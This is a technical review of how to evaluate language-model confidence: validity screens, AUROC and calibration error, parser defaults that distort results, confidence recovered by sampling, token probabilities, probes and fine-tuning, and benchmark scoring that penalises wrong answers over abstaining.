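*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a set of 524 questions in six groups, based on cognitive psychology experiments on topics such as attention and learning. After each answer, the model chooses whether to keep or withdraw it, and then whether to bet that it is right. *Screen Before You Interpret* applies the screen to the keep-or-withdraw choice on 452 of the questions, which have two options each and an answer key.

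Of the 20 models, 15 are Valid, four Indeterminate and one Invalid. This table covers the Indeterminate and Invalid models and two of the Valid ones, with counts derived from the published rates.

| Model | Wrong answers kept | Right answers withdrawn | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 6 | 422 of 446 | Invalid |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 17 of 428 | Indeterminate |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 26 of 27 | 3 of 425 | Indeterminate |
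| Gemini 3 Flash | 20 of 22 | 12 of 430 | Indeterminate |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 45 of 87 | 138 of 365 | Indeterminate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 of 30 | 0 of 422 | Valid |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19 of 47 | 78 of 405 | Valid |

DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers, so a system that discarded every withdrawn answer would have almost no right answers left. But it is unclear whether the withdrawals expressed doubt, because for 37% of its right answers, the model withdrew the answer and then bet that it was right.

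Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking kept nearly all their wrong answers, but each made fewer than the 35 errors needed to certify blanket confidence. GPT-5.4 nano made plenty of errors. It withdrew 48% of its wrong answers and 38% of its right ones, but that difference could be due to chance.

A confidence signal can be rated Valid even if it catches few errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro withdrew only 3 of its 452 answers. All three were wrong, which would happen by chance about once in 3,800 times, so the signal is real, but it would catch only 3 of the model's 30 errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 withdrew 28 of its 47 wrong answers, but also 78 right ones. Both models are rated Valid, and keeping an answer had nearly the same correlation with being right in both (0.31 and 0.29), but their signals would probably suit different uses, such as a hospital and a trivia app.

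The verdicts are also sensitive to the sample of questions. Cacioli drew 1,000 random halves of the questions for each model and screened the model again on each half. Only 6 of the 20 models got the same verdict at least 90% of the time, and Gemma 3 1B did so 27% of the time. Halving the questions halves the errors, so models near a boundary no longer have enough errors for a firm verdict. Changing the threshold for *L* to anything from 0.93 to 0.97 changed no verdict.

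### Cutting a 0–100 scale

Most evaluators ask for a percentage, which they must sort into two categories before they can use the screen. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, released the answers of 33 models to as many as 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 school, university and professional subjects. The models were prompted to rate their confidence from 0 ("pure guess") to 100 ("certain"). A pure guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so these ratings are not quite probabilities and suit ranking measures such as AUROC better than ECE.

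The verdicts on the 33 models depend on the cutoff the evaluator sets for high confidence. With a cutoff of 50, 24 models are Invalid. With a cutoff of 90 or 95, 28 or 29 are Valid. At 100, most models fail again because most of their correct answers fall below the cutoff. The cutoff matters this much because confidence ratings cluster near the top of the scale, with the median model rating 91% of its answers at 90 or above.

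Each of these verdicts is correct for its own threshold. A system that sent answers with confidence below 50 to a human would send almost none, even if the same numbers separated right answers from wrong ones well between 90 and 100. *Screen Before You Interpret* therefore recommends choosing one threshold in advance, if possible the one the finished system will use. Trying six thresholds makes an empty signal more likely to pass. Gemma 3 12B, for example, passes at 95 with an AUROC of 0.505, barely above chance. Using each model's own median as the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because so many answers share the median value that counting them as low instead of high changed the result from 31 Valid models to 28 Invalid ones.

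Computing AUROC on the raw confidence numbers avoids having to choose a cutoff. It ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, which gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 96% of the questions, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. However, a single AUROC can hide differences between subjects. The average across the 33 models was 0.750 for applied professional subjects such as law and medicine, 0.662 for natural science and 0.655 for formal reasoning. Results for a single model in a single subject are too noisy to use, since some are based on fewer than ten errors. A model's overall AUROC can also change between runs. When Cacioli ran GLM-5 again after three months, its AUROC on the same 598 questions rose from 0.697 to 0.759.

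AUROC can also improve without any change in how a model judges its own errors. It rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B. The newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older one had got wrong with a confidence of 70 or more, but its confidence on the remaining errors hardly fell, and its confidence on new errors averaged 91. From Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5, AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798, and confidence on the errors that persisted fell by 8 points. This drop in confidence is more useful to an evaluator who wants to catch the remaining mistakes.

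Verdicts from the keep-or-withdraw test didn't predict these results. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking, which had failed that test or could not be certified, had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77 on MMLU. Three Gemma 3 models that had been rated Valid scored between 0.50 and 0.57. Across the 20 models in both tests, the correlation was −0.07. The prompt also matters within a single format. In Yang and colleagues' data, which cover 11 models, 10 benchmarks and 17 prompts, between 19% and 60% of model-benchmark combinations were Invalid at a cut of 0.9, depending on the prompt. A verdict therefore applies only to the model, prompt and task that were tested.

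### Values that came from the software

The first version of *Screen Before You Interpret* reported that DeepSeek-R1's confidence was inverted, meaning that the model was more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. The finding came from the sixth group of questions in the battery, which had 72 free-text questions. DeepSeek-R1 declined to answer 71 of them. For nearly every refusal, the test software recorded its default response, "keep" and "bet", and the grading program marked the refusals as wrong answers. The model therefore appeared to have made confident errors on questions it had refused to answer.

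| DeepSeek-R1 | Right | Wrong | Wrong, with the 71 refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 24 | 0 | 71 |
| Withdrawn | 422 | 6 | 6 |

With the refusals added, *L* is 71/77, or 0.92, and *RBS* is 0.95 − 0.08 = +0.87, close to the value for perfect inversion. Without the refusals, there are six errors, too few to estimate either index.

The grading program also misgraded answers in the same group. It compared text, so it rejected (1+√5)/2 where the key had "golden ratio", and it accepted 2.7141 for a constant equal to 2.7183. A regrade found that 83 of the 168 supposed errors were right answers in a different notation, and a stricter regrade found 73. The models had kept most of these answers, so right answers looked like confident mistakes. The second version leaves the whole group out of its main analysis.

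The MMLU data contained another default. The parser had inserted a confidence of 50 for 980 of GPT-oss-120B's answers where the real value was missing. The first release of the data therefore described the model as having the most variable confidence of all 33 models and almost no ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.530. Cacioli now reports an AUROC of 0.800 on the 518 answers with a real confidence value. The inserted values were unrelated to whether an answer was right, and only about 12% of the right-wrong pairs used to calculate the 0.530 contained two real values. The 0.800 also needs caution because the 518 answers are not a random sample, and the share of missing values varied from 59% to 74% between subject groups.

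Cacioli could find these mistakes because the raw replies and the parser's log were still available. The default values of 50 recorded for GPT-oss-120B stood out because the model never gave 50 itself. The 100s that Phan and colleagues' judge inserts are harder to find because models also state 100 themselves.

Some parsing errors barely change the results. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, the parser took the confidence value from the model's reasoning instead of its final reply in 82 answers. Correcting these lowers the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.766.

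Other researchers leave such rows out instead of filling in a default. *ObjexMT* (2025) excludes replies in an unreadable format. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) computes accuracy over all answers but the confidence metrics only over those with a valid confidence score. This is sound as long as researchers report the number of missing values for each model. Otherwise, readers can't tell how much the answers used to measure accuracy differ from those used to measure calibration.

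### Simpler checks

An evaluator can often spot an empty signal without a screen, most quickly by counting the answers in each confidence bin. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, and found all 2,000 of its answers in the top bin, with a mean confidence of 0.999 and an accuracy of 55.6%. The confidence values were token probabilities, so reading confidence from inside a model doesn't guarantee that it varies. The bin count doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the signal can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all, because values such as 0.99 and 0.9999 fall into the same bin but could still rank the answers correctly.

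AUROC measures how well a signal ranks correct answers above wrong ones, and several research groups now treat it as the main measure. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) compared two signals from one image model on the same answers. Stated confidence had a better ECE than the internal signal (0.011 against 0.053) but a much worse AUROC (0.56 against 0.95). In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), the calibration curves of two such signals looked the same on clear images, although one had an AUROC of 0.49 and the other 0.92.

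*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a language model that runs on users' own devices. Its stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8, and its AUROC was 0.471, with an interval from 0.456 to 0.485.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) also reports *L*, without the clinical name, as the share of errors made with a confidence of at least 0.9. It reports an AUROC for confidence as well, without which the share would be hard to interpret. If a model gives 90% of its wrong answers with high confidence, the signal is empty when it also gives 90% of its right answers with high confidence, but useful when it gives all of its right answers that way.

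Psychologists would probably use *meta-d′*, a measure from signal detection theory, the statistical study of how observers tell signals from noise. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) uses it to compare confidence scales because it separates a general habit of rating high or low from how well the ratings distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The calculation needs a correction when nearly all ratings fall at one end of the scale, as they do when confidence is nearly constant, so an evaluator would still have to check the spread of the ratings first.

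### What the screen adds to a correlation test

The obvious alternative to the screen is to test whether confidence correlates with correctness. The five models in the keep-or-withdraw test that were not rated Valid are the same five that would fail the correlation test, because a Valid rating now requires passing it. Cacioli accepts that the screen detects nothing the correlation test would miss, but an evaluator can use it to decide what to do next. Gemini 3.1 Pro needs more questions that it gets wrong, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs a different way of expressing confidence. A correlation near zero would not distinguish these two cases.

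For most purposes, an evaluator could tell a usable confidence signal from an empty one using AUROC with its interval, *L* and *F<sub>p</sub>* at the planned threshold, and a count of the excluded rows. The labels Valid and Invalid add a convention that has had little testing. One person designed the screen and set several of its rules, including the requirement that *RBS* be below zero, using the same data that the paper reports. Nobody has yet shown that the verdicts hold on new data or predict how a deployed system performs. The study of seven small models on trivia questions used an earlier version of the screen, so its verdicts follow older rules, although its counts of saturated values don't depend on those rules.

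Outsiders also can't audit some of the data behind the 20 verdicts. For the 452 questions, the public files contain the answer key but not the text of the models' replies. If the software recorded a default value when a model refused one of these questions, as it did in the free-text group, nobody outside the project could detect it.

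## Can confidence be measured in a model that does not state it?

Model B gave 100 answers without stating its confidence, but an evaluator who can still query it may be able to get a confidence value for each answer. Anyone who can send the model text can ask again or sample repeated answers. Reading token probabilities requires an interface that returns them, and training a probe or fine-tuning the model requires access to its weights.

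### Asking again

The remedy that takes the least extra computation is a better prompt, which adds one short reply per question. The evaluator can explain what the numbers mean, change the scale, or ask the model to hedge when unsure. Cacioli found near-constant percentages in seven small models but tried only one minimal numeric prompt. He notes that a model that fails with that prompt may give a valid signal under more detailed questioning.

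*Rescaling confidence* compares confidence scales from 0–5 up to 0–100, along with irregular ones such as 0–73. Models clustered their answers on a few round numbers, and a 0–20 scale gave more informative confidence than the usual 0–100. Finer steps can't explain the improvement, because a 0–20 scale has 21 levels, the same as the number of multiples of 5 from 0 to 100.

Asking a model for its confidence several times and averaging the answers achieves less. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did this with three open models, prompting each three times per question. Over five question sets, mean ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.276 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.439 to 0.417 for Ministral 8B.

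Another approach is to ask the model for hedges. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions. One prompt asked for a short explanation, an answer hedged where necessary, and a confidence from 0 to 100. A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, then read each reply with the number removed and scored how certain it sounded. Averaged over all 80 models, these hedge scores beat both stated numbers and token probabilities by roughly 10% on ECE and AUROC, but the AUROCs of individual models are less favourable to hedge scores.

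| Model | Accuracy | Stated number | Token probability | Hedges, scored by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 24.8% | 0.526 | 0.570 | 0.763 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 26.3% | 0.495 | 0.486 | 0.760 |
| GPT-4o | 72.6% | 0.706 | 0.646 | 0.728 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.748 | 0.684 | 0.748 |
| Grok 3 | 77.4% | 0.790 | 0.703 | 0.774 |

Hedge scores help most with the weakest models and not at all with some of the strongest. Tao and colleagues explain that small models often ignored the instructions or gave no sign of doubt. The judge gave such replies low confidence, and many of them were wrong. The judge also saw the question, so its own knowledge may have influenced the score, even though it was told to go by the answer alone. Mistral 7B's 0.760 may therefore measure the judge's ability to spot a bad reply more than any doubt Mistral 7B expressed.

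Elaborate prompts also make some replies unusable. Tao and colleagues dropped an average of 17% of replies, and up to 5,000 from Qwen3 0.6B, because their software could not extract an answer or a confidence value.

An evaluator who tries twenty prompts on the same questions and reports the best one will probably overstate how good the signal is. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) compares this to specification search, in which a statistician keeps changing the analysis until it gives a good result. The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report results on another.

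### Sampling the same question many times

If a model gives no usable confidence under any prompt, the evaluator can ask it the same question repeatedly, with random sampling, and use how often the answers agree as the measure of confidence. Yona and colleagues estimated intrinsic confidence in a similar way.

The method works on any model that returns text, but taking ten samples requires ten extra answers per question, which takes a lot of compute if the model reasons at length. Ten samples also give an imprecise estimate. If the model would give the same answer 70% of the time in the long run, the standard error is about 14 percentage points. For free-text answers, the evaluator also needs a rule for deciding when two answers mean the same thing.

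Tao and colleagues measured confidence in the Qwen3 models in two ways, by agreement among ten samples and by the confidence the model stated. For the 32B model, agreement gave an ECE of 0.082 and an AUROC of 0.817, while stated confidence gave an ECE of 0.228 and an AUROC of 0.689. For the 8B model, using agreement improved AUROC much less, from 0.712 to 0.734.

Agreement fails as a measure of confidence when a model makes the same mistake every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a wrong answer a *self-consistent error* if 15 new samples all have the same meaning as the original. Agreement gives every such error a confidence of 100%. Althoubi (2026) reports in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* that a detector based on how widely the sampled meanings were spread had an AUROC of 0.46 on these errors and 0.88 on the others. The 0.46 is low almost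 by definition, because the researchers selected those errors for their agreement. Their frequency matters more, and in that study they were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones.

Althoubi tested whether reasoning makes the problem worse. Qwen3 models can answer with or without written reasoning from the same weights, so the comparison changes nothing else about the model. For each problem, Althoubi drew eight answers and calculated the chance that two randomly picked wrong ones coincide:

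$$C = \sum_{a} \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of wrong answers, and *n<sub>a</sub>* is the number that give the wrong answer *a*. If four of six wrong answers give one value and two give another, *C* is (12 + 2) / 30, or 0.47.

Reasoning raised the average of *C* in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks. For the 32B model on MATH-500, the average rose from 0.30 to 0.49. The increase also appeared in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could restrict to problems the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. But reasoning also made errors rarer, reducing the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right from 37% to 14% on average. An evaluator who has validated agreement with reasoning off should therefore validate it again with reasoning on.

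On multiple-choice questions, a model may give the same answer across samples because it favours a position in the list. Althoubi cites a study by Ding in which shuffling the options cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 0.50 to 0.29. The data came from students' own runs with unrecorded model versions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Shuffling the options between samples is still an easy precaution.

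### Reading token probabilities

Where the interface still returns token probabilities, they cost nothing extra. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 2,522 questions from the United States medical licensing exam. The models answered each question with a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the study compared this stated confidence with the probability of the chosen letter. It did not include Claude or Gemini because their interfaces returned no log probabilities at the time.

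The models mostly stated their confidence in multiples of 5, and typical values ranged from 90 for Llama 3.1 70B to 100 for GPT-3.5. The probability of the answer letter had a higher AUROC than stated confidence for every model, ranging from 0.71 to 0.87 compared with 0.51 to 0.70. When GPT-4o's letter probability was above the best cutoff, 98% of its answers were right, compared with 66% below it. With the best cutoff for stated confidence, the figures were 95% and 79%. Bentegeac and colleagues fitted both cutoffs to the results, so the differences might be smaller on new questions.

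The probabilities ranked answers well but did not match how often the answers were correct. The best cutoff for GPT-4o was 100% after rounding, so even a probability of 99% was a reason to doubt the answer. Gemma 2 9B's letter probabilities had a Brier score of 0.35, whereas always predicting the model's overall accuracy would score no worse than 0.25. To get calibrated values, evaluators have to correct such probabilities using one set of labelled questions and test the correction on another.

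Tao and colleagues reached the opposite verdict on several of the same models. The table gives AUROC in both studies.

| Model | Medical exam: stated | Medical exam: probability of the letter | MMLU-Pro: stated | MMLU-Pro: probability of the whole reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
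| Phi-3 Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

Stated confidence performs similarly in the two studies, but token probability is clearly better than stated confidence in one and clearly worse in the other. This is probably partly because the teams used different tokens. Bentegeac and colleagues used only the answer letter, while Tao and colleagues averaged over the whole reply, including the explanation, where a low probability may reflect unusual wording and have nothing to do with the answer. When Bentegeac and colleagues scored the whole reply of Llama 3.1 70B, the AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.77, a milder version of the same effect. The questions and prompts also differed, so the choice of tokens may not explain the whole gap.

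Reading only the letter doesn't solve the problem for models that reason before answering. Althoubi found that a higher answer probability from Qwen3 8B predicted a right answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on. This may be because the reasoning has already fixed the answer by the time the model writes it, so the answer's probability mostly measures how surely the model copies its own conclusion.

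In long answers, the difficulty is using confidence to locate specific errors. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks such as matrix multiplication, where software can check every entry. Confidence could help separate right lines from wrong ones but often failed to do so for individual entries. Reasoning improved accuracy but made confidence worse at ranking right output above wrong output. Tao and colleagues, by contrast, found modest AUROC gains from reasoning, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that reasoning will improve or worsen the ranking.

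In free text, a model can also split its probability between two ways of making the same statement. In Dixon's example, a model assigns 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation" under one prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 under a reworded one. The more probable phrase changes, but the total for an urgent case stays at 0.60. The evaluator has to decide in advance which phrases mean the same thing, then use separate data to fit a mapping from phrase probabilities to calibrated ones. In Dixon's tests on two models, probabilities obtained this way beat the numbers the models printed, though they still depended on the order of the evidence in the prompt.

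### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally while answering, to predict whether the answer is right. It doesn't depend on what the model writes. Training a probe requires the model's weights and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Once trained, it needs only one run of the model per question.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, also by Cacioli, compares several measures of confidence in Gemma 3 4B. On 1,000 trivia questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, and the model gave near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time. The entropy of the first answer token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, reached 0.701. A probe on the last layer, trained on 2,000 other trivia questions, reached 0.805. Cacioli tried six combinations of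 layer and token position for the probe. All six beat stated confidence, with AUROCs from 0.619 in the first layer to 0.837 in a middle one. He had designated the last-layer probe as the main one, so 0.805 is a fairer figure to quote than 0.837.

These results show that Gemma's activations hold some information about its errors. But a probe learns from answers already marked right or wrong, and it may learn that Gemma tends to miss questions about obscure actors without detecting anything like doubt about a particular answer. An evaluator can check this by training a second classifier on the text of the questions alone. If it predicts errors as well as the probe does, the hidden states have added nothing. A probe can also fail on new subjects, and Cacioli trained and tested his on questions from the same collection.

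### Training the model to state its confidence

Fine-tuning is meant to turn such internal information into a number the model writes itself. Cacioli preregistered an attempt on Gemma 3 4B. He sampled ten answers to each of the 2,000 training questions, counted the correct ones and converted the count into a target confidence, from 5% for none correct to 95% for all ten. He then trained the model to write its most frequent answer followed by the target.

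The preregistered plan kept only questions whose most frequent answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. That left 1,107 questions, nearly all with a target confidence of 95%, and removed 893, most with a target of 5%. With almost no examples of low confidence, the model learned to write a high number every time, and under the plan's decision rule, Cacioli had to stop. In a later, exploratory run, he trained on all 2,000 questions.

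| Gemma 3 4B | AUROC of stated confidence | Accuracy | Near-maximum confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.554 | 57.2% | 97.7% |
| Preregistered training | 0.509 | 49.6% | 98.4% |
| Exploratory training | 0.774 | 49.7% | 49.8% |

The exploratory run partly succeeded. A control model that Cacioli trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets had an AUROC of only 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets and not from fine-tuning itself. But the exploratory model's accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points, and it used almost no confidence values other than 95% and 5%. It gave 95% on 498 questions and was right on 77.1% of them, and it gave 5% on 494 and was right on 22.3%. Its confidence therefore helped separate right answers from wrong ones but was 17 to 18 points too extreme at both ends. On MMLU exam questions, which were not part of the training, AUROC rose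 only from 0.535 to 0.616.

The paper reports a gain in AUROC of 0.168, with an interval from 0.132 to 0.203, but the difference between 0.774 and 0.554 is 0.220. It also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for agreement among ten samples and describes the fine-tuned model as retaining about three quarters of that signal. But the 0.999 comes from counting how many samples were right, which requires the answer key. Agreement measured without a key would score lower whenever the model repeats a wrong answer. The experiment used one model and one random seed, and the successful run still needs a preregistered replication.

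Wang and colleagues found the same shortage of low-confidence examples in their reinforcement learning. They proved that the training update to each confidence value is proportional to how often the model already gives it, so values it almost never gives hardly change. They therefore fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning, using a method they call CalibSFT. They sampled 50 answers per question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, a right answer gets (0.6 + 1) / 2 = 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0.3. Because 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1, they then drew equal numbers of examples for each target value. They trained the model on the confidence targets for all answers, but on the reasoning of only the right ones. CalibSFT improved calibration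 and discrimination across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement learning methods, with similar accuracy.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, obtained good results with a simple reward. A model that states confidence *p* receives 2*p* − *p*² if it is right and −*p*² if it is wrong. If its true chance of being right is *q*, the expected reward is

$$q(2p - p^2) - (1-q)p^2 = 2qp - p^2$$

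which is highest when *p* equals *q*. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. A constant confidence equal to that accuracy would have a Brier score of 0.230, so the trained model did more than lower all its numbers to match its average.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever a step seemed unreliable. The reward was highest for a right answer without the marker and lowest for a wrong answer without it. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. A system can respond to the marker by looking up a fact before the model settles on an answer, which a number at the end doesn't allow.

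Training a model to state its confidence accurately can help less on questions unlike those it was trained on. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, with a loss that averages the Brier score over every confidence value the model might write. For Llama 3.1 8B, ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041 on HotpotQA, but only from 0.377 to 0.196 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that the problem is having models write their confidence, because even trained models still rely on a handful of values that they give to both right and wrong answers. Its method, CREDO, reads confidence from the model's output probabilities instead.

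### Whose calibration has the evaluator measured?

Suppose the evaluator samples model B ten times per question. Agreement is 90% on 50 of its answers, of which 45 are right, and 70% on the other 50, of which 35 are right, so the ECE is 0. This result depends on the number of samples, the sampling temperature and the rule for matching answers, as well as on model B. A higher temperature would probably reduce the agreement and raise the ECE, even though the 100 original answers would be the same. Someone who asks model B a question once still gets an answer with no stated uncertainty, and one in five of those answers is wrong.

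Each method's result depends partly on something the evaluator adds or changes. Amit and colleagues compared several corrections and applied the best before computing ECE, so their ECE values describe the models with that correction applied. Dixon explicitly disclaims access to a model's "true belief". A probe learns from the answer key, and a judge's scores for hedges may partly reflect its own view of the answer. Fine-tuning produces a different model, and the fine-tuned Gemma also answered fewer questions correctly. Even taking a majority vote changes what the evaluator is testing. Tao and colleagues measured Qwen3 32B's accuracy at 69.7% for single answers and 72.3% for the majority answer.

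The argument for accepting a recovered signal is that it shows the model has information about whether its answers are correct. If stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.554 and a probe reaches 0.805, a developer can improve how the model reports confidence without first making its errors detectable. Cacioli calls this a readout failure and cites Miao and Ungar, who found that calibration and stated confidence lie along unrelated directions in a model's internal activity. Their finding also limits the claim, because it suggests that the model makes little use of this information when it states its confidence. Recovered signals are also useful in practice. A hospital that runs its own model could send answers with low token probability to a doctor, and the calibration of that combined system would matter to its patients.

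The argument against counting unstated confidence is that the deployed model still gives no warning. Guo and colleagues call this a visibility problem, since a model may internally encode that its reasoning is fragile and still write a fluent, confident answer. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who read the models' explanations picked up very little of the information about likely errors in the token probabilities. Giving model B an ECE of 0 would credit its developer for a warning that no user receives.

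The objection is decisive for judging how far people can rely on the model as they encounter it, but much weaker for judging whether a better interface or more training could produce a useful warning. Evaluators should therefore label a result from a recovered signal with the whole procedure, such as "model B with agreement among ten samples". The result applies to the product only if the product runs that procedure and shows or acts on the number.

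## What can be scored when a model only answers or declines?

Suppose a bet pays £1 for a win and costs £3 for a loss. Someone who takes it hoping to come out ahead must think the chance of winning is above 75%, and the choice reveals this even if they never mention a percentage. An evaluator can offer a model the same kind of bet on each question, let it decline by saying "I don't know", and score the result without a confidence value.

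### The price of a wrong answer

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose adding such a bet to the instructions of ordinary benchmarks. The evaluator picks a threshold *t* and tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, its expected score for answering is

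$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive when *q* is greater than *t* and negative when *q* is smaller, so answering pays only above the threshold. At *t* = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, at 0.75 it costs 3, and at 0.9 it costs 9. (The 2025 text gives 2 for the middle case, which is a slip.)

Several large exams have used penalties of this kind, including India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues stress that those exams state the scoring in their instructions. If a benchmark doesn't announce its penalty, its instructions don't indicate how cautious a model should be.

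The two invented models from earlier sections show how the ranking depends on the penalty. Model A is 90% confident in 60 of its answers and 50% confident in the other 40. It now answers only when its confidence reaches *t*, while Model B always answers.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Model A: right, wrong, declined | A's score per question | B's score per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
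| 0 | 0 | 74, 26, 0 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 74, 26, 0 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 54, 6, 40 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 54, 6, 40 | 0 | −1.00 |

B scores higher when the penalty for errors is small, because it knows more of the answers. A overtakes it at *t* = 0.65, where a wrong answer loses about 1.9 points, because A can decline the questions it is least likely to get right. Above *t* = 0.8, B would score higher by declining every question, which the evaluator can work out from B's 80 right and 20 wrong answers.

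### Why accuracy grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks use the scoring rule in the first row of the table, where a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this rule declining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes, because some answer always has a chance above zero of being right. Of two models with the same knowledge, the one that guesses when unsure gets the higher score. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that the argument is stronger for multiple-choice questions, where even a random pick has a fair chance of being right. In free text, a blind guess at someone's date of birth gains almost nothing on average.

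Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading scale may rank "I don't know" below a fair reply that contains made-up facts.

A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, gives a real example of models like A and B. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

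| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.08 points, a twelfth of the credit for a right answer. When prompted to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy had come from declining questions, not from being less able to answer them.

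Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on four larger models: the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Accuracy fell for all four models, from 49% to 36% for Grok 4, but their scores with a penalty of 1 rose. A developer who judged the safeguard by accuracy would therefore reject it.

These results show that accuracy grading penalises caution, but they don't show how much of the guessing in today's models it has caused. The link is most direct where developers use a benchmark for training as well as testing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* gives the example of GSM8K, whose mathematics problems also provide rewards in reinforcement learning. A reply without a matching number earns zero, so training never favours an honest "I don't know" over a wrong answer. Better models won't remove the problem, because some real questions are unanswerable however capable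 the model is, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out.

### One choice gives no calibration curve

A penalty score measures a model's decisions at one confidence threshold. Suppose model B answers all 100 questions at *t* = 0.5. If it followed the rule, its confidence was above 50% each time, but it could have been 55% on every question or 99% on every question. Both would produce the same answers and the same score of 0.60, but the ECE would be 0.25 at 55% confidence and 0.19 at 99%.

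Declining also hides information. At *t* = 0.75, model A declines 40 questions, and that run doesn't show that it would have got half of them right. The evaluator has to ask all 40 again at *t* = 0, where declining has no advantage, to find out whether the model was right to decline.

The score also mixes knowledge with judgement, because a model can raise it either by learning more facts or by choosing better which questions to decline. Calibration error, by contrast, doesn't measure accuracy. Kalai and colleagues note that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time and have a calibration error of zero. With a penalty for errors, the same model would get the lowest possible score.

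### Asking at several thresholds

The evaluator can narrow down a model's confidence by asking the same question at several thresholds, each time in a new chat.

| At *t* = 0.5 | At *t* = 0.75 | At *t* = 0.9 | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | Declines | Declines | Below 50% |
| Answers | Declines | Declines | 50 to 75% |
| Answers | Answers | Declines | 75 to 90% |
| Answers | Answers | Answers | Above 90% |

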